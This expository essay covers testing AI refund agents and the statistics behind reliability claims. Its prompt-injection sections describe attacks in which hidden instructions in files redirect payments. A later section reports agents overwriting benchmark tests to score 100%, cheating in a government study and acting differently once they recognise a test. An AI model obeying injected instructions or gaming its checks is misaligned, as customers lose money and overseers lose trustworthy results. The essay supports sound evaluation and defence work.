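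These results also do not provide the failure rate that a certificate needs. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues concede that nobody can yet define failure or specify the operating conditions for agents in general, which may encounter any website, tool or request. The refund agent is an easier case because it has a short list of tools, a written policy that defines most failures and a stated group of customers. The bank could therefore measure a meaningful failure rate for this one job.

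Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before letting an agent work unsupervised, but leave each organisation to choose those scores. In a submission to NIST on its draft benchmark guidance, Princeton University researchers offered the framework as a way to measure more than accuracy.

### Testing for prompt injection

All of these measures assume that nobody is trying to mislead the agent. A refund agent reads messages from customers and documents from shops, and either could contain hidden instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this threat that developers still use. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. In the bank, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill from a file in which an attacker has hidden instructions to send money elsewhere.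 Software then checks what the agent did to the accounts. The designers did not use a language model as the grader because instructions that fool the agent might fool the grader too.

The first version had 97 user tasks, which the designers combined with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. The current version has 949 cases, 144 of them in the bank, according to *SecOPD* (2026). AgentDojo reports three measures:

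- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task, without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

*SecOPD* lets one run count as a success for both the user and the attacker. A test report should state whether its definitions of success allow this overlap.

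The attack success rate is misleading without the other two, since an agent that does nothing cannot be hijacked. In a test on AgentDojo tasks in *CT0* (2026), one filter cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the agent also completed fewer normal tasks, down from 23 to 13 out of 32. With a different filter, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 22 tasks, so good protection doesn't have to reduce task completion this much. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 8.4% of cases, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

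A cautious agent can also appear resistant to attacks. In the initial trials of *Render Before Reading* (2026), the same model fell for no attacks, but the records showed that it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification, to reduce the effect of this hesitation on the results. A bank might welcome some hesitation, but it needs to know whether its agent recognised an attack or was reluctant to make any payment.

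The newest models resist known attacks very well. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no prompt injection attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic tested the safety of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. On a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Two years earlier, Debenedetti and colleagues had found that a simple generic attack worked on many models, and that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

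People who invent new attacks find more weaknesses than tests that reuse known ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks reused from Gray Swan's arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. As NIST observes, growing resistance to known attacks makes it harder to build informative benchmarks.

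Letting the attacker adapt makes the test harder. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses a version of AgentDojo in which a language model revises its attack up to six times. This version may still be too easy, since *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* finds that the same attacker rarely succeeds even against the previous generation of models. When groups of capable models worked together on the attacks, they still succeeded against current models.

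The attacker's goal matters as much as the wording. Most tests use goals far removed from the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests goals close to the request, so that the result still looks like a proper answer but contains an error or something harmful. The refund agent, for example, could issue a real refund for the wrong amount. All seven models tested did worse on these attacks, in both language tasks and agent tasks. Against a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, 3.2% of the standard attacks succeeded, compared with 36.7% of those that aimed at a plausible error. A bank that tests only for blatant theft could easily miss this weakness.

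The number of attempts also changes the result. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The observed 63% suggests that some scenarios were much safer than others, so a tester should report results for each scenario as well as the average. A fraudster can send the refund agent as many messages as the bank allows, so a limit on attempts is part of the agent's security.

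Developers' published figures are hard to compare for the same reasons. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares documents from the first half of 2026. It lists four settings in which Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, some with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks in one setting, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Results also depend on the route of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. The refund agent faces both routes, so testing it only against chat attacks would leave out attacks through the shop's documents.

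## When do test scores mislead?

A bank can run all these tests on its refund agent and still get the wrong error rate, with nothing in the score to show what went wrong. The answer key may be wrong, the simulated customer may not act like a real one, the grader may pass a bad run, or the agent may behave differently because it is being tested.

### Faulty tasks

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests of AI agents. It covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability the designers want to measure. Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader shows the agent did the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome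 validity, and all ten had gaps in how their developers reported results.

On τ-bench, the simulated shop and airline from the previous section, an agent that sent only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The idle agent passed because some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct end state is then an unchanged database, which an agent can reach by doing nothing. In the shop, only 6% of tasks have this flaw.

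The bank's own test could easily have the same weakness, since many of its cases should involve refunds that the policy forbids. If the tester reports a single pass rate, an agent that has crashed gets credit for every forbidden refund it doesn't pay. Separate pass rates for allowed and forbidden refunds would reveal the failure, because the agent would score 0% on the allowed ones.

Faulty tasks can also make an agent look worse than it is. In OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, 13 of the 46 browser tasks broke when the websites they relied on changed. According to Zhu and colleagues, this lowered one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

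Test scores also mislead when the answer key is wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited τ-bench by hand in *SABER* and, according to Rabanser and colleagues, found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one task, a customer's flight is delayed but she doesn't want to change or cancel her booking. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to send her a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

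Many instructions to the simulated customers were also too vague, 31 of 50 for the airline and 53 of 115 for the shop. One customer had to pay with "the credit card" although she had two on file, and the grader accepted only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the flaws in the data capped scores at about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. Correcting the airline tasks changed which model came first:

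| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

The gaps on the original tasks are small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-5's lead over Qwen3 on the corrected tasks probably isn't. A buyer who relied on the original scores would have had no reason to pick GPT-5. Some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions, which make a task easier as well as fairer.

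Wrong answer keys distort scores other than accuracy. For example, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' scores on all 50 airline tasks with their scores on the 26 sound ones. Predictability and safety scores were almost always better on the sound tasks, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

Developers have since fixed many of these errors. Cuadron and colleagues published a corrected version, τ-BenchVerified. In March 2026 the software company Sierra released τ³-Bench, a successor to the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, with corrections to the airline, shop and telecoms tasks. Many of these corrections came from outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and some came from Anthropic.

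The repairs are incomplete, though. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks on runs already known to be correct or incorrect. On 23 airline tasks, an agent that did nothing still received full marks. On 33 other tasks, the grader rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one near miss, such as a run with one step missing or one value slightly wrong. On average, the graders of these 33 tasks caught only 53% of a task's near misses. Because the test included banking tasks, which Sierra added in March 2026, the idle-agent flaw probably survived that month's repairs.

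The new banking tasks needed repairs too. *SENTINEL* (2026) compared 2,572 failed runs with the answer keys and found tasks that no correct agent could pass, because the key contradicted the policy or depended on something the policy left open. Other benchmarks also need repairs. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, changed 28 tasks in May, and several that no agent had ever solved turned out to be solvable. A certificate that includes a benchmark score therefore needs to include the benchmark's version number.

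### Simulated customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's score. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent solved 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this difference may be noise, since each figure averages three runs that varied by several points. But a vendor who can choose the simulator can probably get a better score, so a test report should name the simulator.

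They then replaced the simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, recruiting about 40 for most groups. They picked 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. Each person followed written instructions for four tasks and chatted with the same GPT-4o agent.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, close to its 50% average with simulated customers, which resulted from how the researchers chose the tasks. The simulation was much less accurate at particular levels of difficulty, where the gap averaged 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time.

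Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of only five simulated runs each. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even with a perfect simulated customer, these runs would therefore understate the agent's success rate on the tasks ranked hardest.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, but 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Task selection can't explain this difference, because every group drew on the same 18 tasks. The difference also remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the latter group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

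Tests with simulated customers also predicted the agent's performance less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap was 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. A bank that tested only with simulated customers could approve an agent that fails one group of customers much more often than another, and learn of the problem only from complaints.

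Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers were politer than people. Phrases such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% of people's. The researchers blamed the customer for 62% of failed conversations with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. The bank can't dismiss such failures, since its real customers will also misunderstand questions and leave things out.

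Simulated customers sometimes depart from their instructions. In *SEATauBench* (2026), a language model reviewed 150 airline conversations in English and found critical errors by the simulated customer in 38. If the simulated customer asks for the wrong refund, an agent that does exactly as asked will fail the task.

The study with real people used one older agent, one kind of shop and only English. Newer agents may cope better with varied language, so the dialect gap could be smaller today. But the bank can only find out by testing its own agent with the people who will use it.

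### Graders

Software can check whether the refund agent paid the right amount, but it can't easily check whether the agent explained a refusal clearly or gave misleading advice. For that, testers use people or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's behaviour.

The obvious way to check a judge is to count how often it agrees with a person, but this can mislead badly when most runs are fine. Suppose a person reviews 100 runs and finds ten violations. A judge that passes every run agrees with the person 90% of the time without catching a single violation. Chance-corrected agreement deals with this. The most common version, Cohen's kappa, is

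κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each grader passes a run. For the judge that passes everything, p_e is also 0.90, so κ is 0. Now take a judge that catches five of the ten violations and wrongly flags five good runs. It also agrees with the person 90% of the time, but p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1. Cohen's kappa works for two fixed graders. Related statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha, can handle larger panels and missing grades.

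Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and language models and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. This count is fairly reliable, because three language models independently coded the same papers and their results largely matched his. It can't be generalized to the whole field, since he chose papers to illustrate particular failures. Five of the 26 did no grading of their own, so among the 50 papers that did, 21 reported no such statistic. His broader claim that about 80% of the papers omitted, misused or incompletely reported these statistics is less certain, because the figure ranged from 61% to 84% across Caban's coding and the models'.

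Researchers who have measured LLM judges report mixed results. In one comparison that Caban cites, two people agreed at κ = 0.835, while a judge built on GPT-4o mini reached 0.567. A panel of three models reached only 0.432, so adding judges doesn't guarantee better grading. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark with 500 tasks. When they gave it identical input twice, at a setting meant to minimise randomness, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected 47 correct answers because of a change in wording.

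A software grader always gives the same input the same verdict, but that verdict can be wrong. If a grader only searches the agent's reply for "€40", it will pass "I cannot refund the €40". Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass a few τ-bench tasks by pasting the whole database into its reply. Agreement statistics don't apply to a single fixed rule, so the tester has to check whether the rule correctly defines success.

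### Do the errors multiply?

Caban proposes that errors in tasks, simulation and grading compound. He assigns each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and states that the test's total validity is at most the product of the three (V_total ≤ V1 × V2 × V3). In his example, a test loses 30% of its valid signal to its tasks, 20% to its simulated users and 25% to its graders, so at most 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42).

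He calls the model heuristic because he has not proved the inequality. The model assumes that the stages fail independently, and it multiplies three different kinds of quantity as if they were on the same scale. V1 depends on how far the test's tasks differ from an ideal set that nobody can observe. V2 measures how well results with simulated users match results with real users, and V3 is an agreement statistic like kappa.

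The number of sound runs depends heavily on the assumption that faults occur independently. Suppose that faulty tasks spoil 30 of 100 runs, unrealistic customers spoil 20 and grading errors spoil 25. If these faults are independent, 42 runs remain sound. If they overlap as much as possible, 70 remain, and if they never overlap, 25 remain. On this reading, 42% is a middle case, not an upper limit. Errors can also cancel out in the average, for example when easy customers raise the pass rate and a strict grader lowers it.

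The inputs are uncertain too. For τ-bench's shop, Caban uses V1 = 0.62, which comes from the idle agent's 38% success rate on the airline tasks. Its 6% success rate on the shop tasks would give 0.94. He leaves V3 blank because the grader is a fixed rule, so he rightly calculates no total. The bank shouldn't multiply its agent's score by 0.42 or any similar number. The model is more useful as a reminder to measure all three stages, since a very accurate grader can't make up for bad tasks.

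### Agents that pursue the score

A capable agent can also raise its score without doing the task. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% by replacing the tests with one that always passes. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar exploit that scored 100% on three other benchmarks, because the graders ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

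Models do take such shortcuts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked models to find hidden text in simulated computer systems while staying within stated limits. Every model tested for cheating tried to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Across 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and that when a user challenged the models, they described the rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time. A tester therefore can't rely on asking the agent whether it followed the rules.

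An agent that recognises a test might behave better than it normally would. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored. If so, they had evidently recognised that they were being tested. This doesn't show that they would have behaved differently elsewhere, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

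An agent may easily recognise a refund test from its invented names and unusually polite customers. If it checks the policy more carefully during the test than it does for real customers, the measured error rate will be too low, and repeating the test won't correct it.

### What an evaluator can check

The evaluator can start by writing private tasks. Developers may have trained newer models on public benchmarks, which is one reason Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model older than τ-bench. Private tasks avoid this, but they also lose the outside scrutiny that uncovered τ-bench's errors. Someone other than the author should therefore check each task, and Zhang and colleagues' method is a practical way to do it:

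- A correct run must pass, and so must the same run with a harmless extra lookup.
- An idle agent must fail. For a forbidden refund, this means that the grader must also require the agent to tell the customer it has refused.
- Near misses must fail, such as a refund of €41 instead of €40.

The evaluator also needs to read the trajectories, the full records of what the agent did, including those of runs that passed. Cuadron and colleagues found that only 14–18% of an agent's steps on τ-bench changed the database, so a reviewer with little time can start with those, such as payments. The reviewer still has to read the rest, because a grader that compares databases can't detect whether the agent skipped a step that changes nothing in them, such as checking the customer's identity.

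The agent's written reasoning may be less useful than the record of its actions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

If an LLM judge did the grading, two people should regrade a sample without seeing its verdicts or each other's. Violations are rare, so the sample should include extra runs that the judge flagged, and the evaluator has to correct for these extra runs when estimating overall rates. The evaluator should check how well the two people agree with each other before comparing their verdicts with the judge's. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health and agreed less than chance would predict. If the bank's reviewers disagree that much about what counts as misleading advice,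 the bank should clarify its definition before trying to improve the judge. Caban proposes an agreement of at least 0.80 for decisions about deployment, but this threshold is a convention, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that the test measures the right thing.

The remaining check is to compare test results with real use. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) offers a suitable design, which replaces the simulated customers with people and keeps the agent, tasks and grader the same. Caban suggests using at least 50 matched tasks and reporting results separately for different groups of users. The people should include speakers of the dialects common among the bank's customers.

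Even these participants know that their own money is not at stake, and the agent may still recognise the test. Once the agent handles real refunds, the bank can have employees grade a random sample using the test's criteria. If the agent pays forbidden refunds noticeably more often than the test predicted, the bank should stop relying on the test's figure, even if it doesn't yet know which part of the test was flawed.

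## How many test runs does a safety claim need?

A refund agent that pays no forbidden refunds in a test may still pay some in real use, because rare failures often don't show up in a short test. The number of test runs without a failure limits how high its failure rate could plausibly be.

### The zero-failure bound

If an agent fails each run independently with probability p, the probability that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1% of the time will complete 100 runs without a failure about 37% of the time (0.99^100), so 100 such runs are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

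For 95% confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean test has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. An agent with a higher failure rate than this would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this agent's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

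| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Comparing two agents' average scores can take even more runs. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes through a whole benchmark, and a one-point improvement takes 36. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, nine passes are 4,500 runs per agent, more than the 3,000 runs without a failure that rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

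A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. If the limit is a 0.1% failure rate and an agent's true rate is half that, the agent has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 clean runs. To give this agent an 80% chance of passing and an agent at the limit only a 5% chance, the tester needs about 19,400 runs and must allow up to 12 failures. *AgentAssay* (2026) and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) both have the tester choose the risks of passing a bad agent and of failing a good one when deciding on the number of runs.

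### Repeated runs of one scenario

Testers often run each scenario several times, but those runs are not independent evidence of how well the agent works in general. If the agent misreads one clause of a refund policy, it will probably fail most runs of any scenario that depends on that clause and pass the rest of the test. Running a scenario that doesn't involve the clause ten times cannot reveal the mistake.

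Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business tasks, including refunds and insurance claims, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. If each run had had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed only about 0.03% of tasks all 20 times.

The correlation ρ measures how similar the results of one scenario's runs are. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. When the tester runs each scenario m times, the total number of runs has to be divided by the design effect:

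design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the bank writes 300 refund scenarios and runs each ten times, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. If the agent never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/545, or about 0.55%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 runs were independent.

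Dividing by the design effect is an approximation, but a simple case gives nearly the same answer. In this case, the agent fails half its runs on certain problem scenarios and none on the rest, which produces a correlation of about 0.5. Ten runs on a problem scenario will almost certainly include a failure (1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%). If the agent passes every run on all 300 scenarios, the bank can conclude that at most 1% of scenarios are problem scenarios. The overall failure rate is half that share, so it is at most about 0.5%.

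If a test produces no failures, the bank has to assume a value for the correlation, because identical results give no variation from which to estimate it. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA's general-assistant tasks and from 0.50 to 0.71 on questions that require searching several documents. These results make 0.5 a reasonable assumption, but their agents failed often, and rare failures may cluster differently. The bank can show how much the assumption matters by reporting several bounds: 0.37% if the correlation is 0.3, 0.73% if it is 0.7, and 1% if it is 1, in which case only the number of scenarios counts.

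Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, more scenarios with fewer repeats give a more precise average. With 3,000 unrelated scenarios run once each, the bank would get its 0.1% bound. But if the bank produced the scenarios from 30 templates by changing names and amounts, each template would be a cluster of 100 runs. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs in the same cluster, the 3,000 runs would give as much information as about 59 independent runs, and the bound would be 5%.

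The bank still needs some repeats to measure pass^k.

### Rules to fix before the test

The calculation assumes that the tester chose the number of runs in advance. Suppose the tester plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure and adds 1,740 more to reach the total required when one failure is allowed. The chance of passing an agent exactly at the 0.1% limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%, because the agent now has two ways to pass. The chance rises much further if a vendor can keep resubmitting the same agent. An agent at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests (1 − 0.95^10).

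One remedy is to divide the 5% risk by the number of attempts allowed. With three attempts, each needs about 4,100 clean runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) froze the pass rule, tasks and analysis software before the first run of its last test of a changed coding agent, and nobody read the results until the end. Because this was the third such test, the experimenters also compared the result with a significance level divided by three.

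If the vendor repairs the agent after a failure, the count starts again with new scenarios. The repair may work only on the scenario that exposed the problem, or it may introduce a new fault.

The rules also have to cover runs that break down. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reruns a task if the test setup, not the agent, determined the outcome, never counts such a run as a pass, and reports how many reruns each agent needed. Without such a rule, a tester could dismiss an agent's failures by blaming the payment simulator. The test ran each of 294 tasks three times. If an agent had passed all 882 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 0.7%, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task.

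### Severity and groups of customers

A bank might tolerate delaying 1% of refunds but not sending 1% to the wrong person. It should therefore set a limit for each kind of failure and count each separately. If an agent delays several refunds but sends none to the wrong person in 3,000 independent runs, the upper bound on its rate of wrong payments is still 0.1%.

Pan and colleagues note that most of an agent's failures are often harmless, while a few are catastrophic. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on how often the agent could fail but doesn't show how bad a failure would be, so the bank has to work that out from what the agent's tools allow it to do.

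Only the runs that could have disproved a claim count as evidence for it. If only 300 of the 3,000 scenarios involve a refund that the policy forbids, a clean test rules out a failure rate above 1% among forbidden requests, not 0.1%. If 150 runs involve customers who speak a particular dialect, the bound for them is 2%. To claim 0.1% for each of five groups, the bank needs 3,000 clean runs per group, or 15,000 in total. If it wants 95% confidence that all five claims are true, it needs about 4,600 per group, or 23,000 in total.

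### Real use and attackers

Every bound applies to the mix of cases the tester drew the scenarios from. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another.

If the mix of test scenarios doesn't match real use, the tester can reweight the results by the expected frequency of each kind of case, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes. Suppose foreign-currency refunds make up 10% of the 3,000 test scenarios but 40% of real requests. The 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate above 1% for these refunds. In the worst case, all the agent's failures occur in these refunds, and its overall failure rate is 40% of 1%, or 0.4%. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of request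 that the tester left out.

A failure rate measured on random messages is much less meaningful when the agent faces attackers, because a fraudster doesn't pick messages at random. If one wording in 100,000 fools the agent, a test of 3,000 random messages will probably miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it every day. The tester should therefore report attacks separately from ordinary failures and state the skill, time and number of attempts the attackers had. If 30 independent teams of similar skill each spend a week attacking the agent and none succeeds, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that another such team would succeed. Their individual messages don't count as extra trials, because messages from the same team aren't independent.

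### What the runs cost

The closest published prices for refund work are for τ-bench's customer-service tasks. *DecisionBench* (2026) reports an average across 11 models, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median across 26 agents. *CFAgentBench* (2026) estimates costs for construction finance. For comparison, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers nine varied benchmarks, and *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) gives medians for recent models on command-line work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) covers tasks that take a model 94 minutes on average.

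| Source | Kind of task | Cost per run | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DecisionBench* | Customer service | $0.15 | $450 |
| *CFAgentBench* | Construction finance, Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.29 | $860 |
| Ndzomga | Airline customer service | $0.44 | $1,320 |
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | Nine varied benchmarks | $1.84 | $5,500 |
| *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* | Command-line work | $0.44–2.47 | $1,320–7,410 |
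| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* | Long command-line work | $48.41 | $145,000 |

For a refund agent, 3,000 runs would probably cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars in model fees, and 30,000 runs would cost ten times as much. Time is not a serious obstacle either. Tasks in *DecisionBench*'s customer-service test took 1.0 to 3.5 minutes on average, so running 3,000 one after another would take about a week at most, and running them in parallel would take much less time.

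These prices are rough. Ndzomga's airline figures range from $0.01 to $3.61 per task, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a 33-fold cost difference between agent configurations on identical tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that errors in accounting for reused text had led to a published cost of $489 for a run that should have cost about $42. The bank can get a better estimate by timing and pricing 50 runs of its own agent. The fees also exclude labour. Writing 3,000 scenarios at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, so the bank may be tempted to write 300 and repeat them.

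Shortcuts developed for leaderboards don't solve this. Ndzomga cuts the number of tasks by 44–70% by keeping only those that agents solved in 30–70% of earlier attempts. The reduced set ranks agents well but predicts their scores much less reliably. It also removes the tasks that agents nearly always pass, where a tester would have to look for rare failures.

### Extreme reliability

Testing becomes impractical when the tolerable failure rate is low enough. Safety-critical aircraft equipment, for example, may have a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if someone with no prior knowledge of a program sees it run for t hours without failing, they should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of testing, or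 about 114,000 years.

NASA's Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers who test 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

A developer's good record adds less confidence than one might hope. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of success in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten projects.

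Adding a second system to check the first doesn't avoid the problem either. If each fails once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli point out that confirming independence requires a test long enough to observe joint failures. In an experiment they cite, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A bank that uses one AI model to check another's refunds has the same problem, especially if both models misread the same clause.

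Some engineers conclude that certifiers should stop using failure probabilities and instead judge how carefully the developer worked. Aviation guidance did this for software in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini object that there is little hard evidence of how well good practice prevents failures. I think they are right that a certifier should state how much confidence the evidence supports, even if it is disappointingly low.

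They also reject the common reading that they set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt is now about the test software and the grader. If the grader misses one wrong payment in five, 3,000 clean runs support an upper bound of 0.125% on the rate of wrong payments, not 0.1%. If the grader can't detect a certain kind of failure at all, more runs won't reveal it.

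The refund agent also doesn't need aircraft-level reliability if the bank limits what a failure can do. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants need separate safety mechanisms. If the bank's agent handles 100,000 refunds a year and pays 0.1% of them wrongly, the €200 limit keeps the loss to about €20,000. A simple program outside the agent can enforce the limit, and engineers can check that program far more thoroughly than they can check the agent.

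Human approval can also lower the reliability that the agent needs. If the agent proposes wrong payments less than 1% of the time and employees catch at least 90% of them, fewer than 0.1% of all proposals become wrong payments. The bank can support the first figure with 299 clean runs. It can support the second by slipping 29 wrong proposals into the employees' normal work, if they catch all of them (0.9^29 ≈ 0.05). Passing both tests gives at least 90% confidence in the combined figure, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the agent's own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) advises buyers to ask for the reviewers' workload as well as the errors that remain, since an employee with hundreds of approvals may stop reading them.

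The bank can then release the agent in stages and use real refunds as evidence. It might start with a €20 limit and have employees approve every payment, then relax these rules as the number of checked cases grows. At 1,000 refunds a day, it would have 30,000 cases in a month. Littlewood and Strigini accept a weaker requirement early in a system's life, but they treat this as an open decision about acceptable risk. The bank should bear that risk by repaying any customer who loses money.

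Field data need as much care as test data. The bank can count a refund decision as correct only if somebody checked it, because a customer may never report a wrong refusal. The bank also has to record how many refund requests the agent handled. Pan and colleagues found no public collection of agent failures with the exposure and operating details needed to estimate failure rates.

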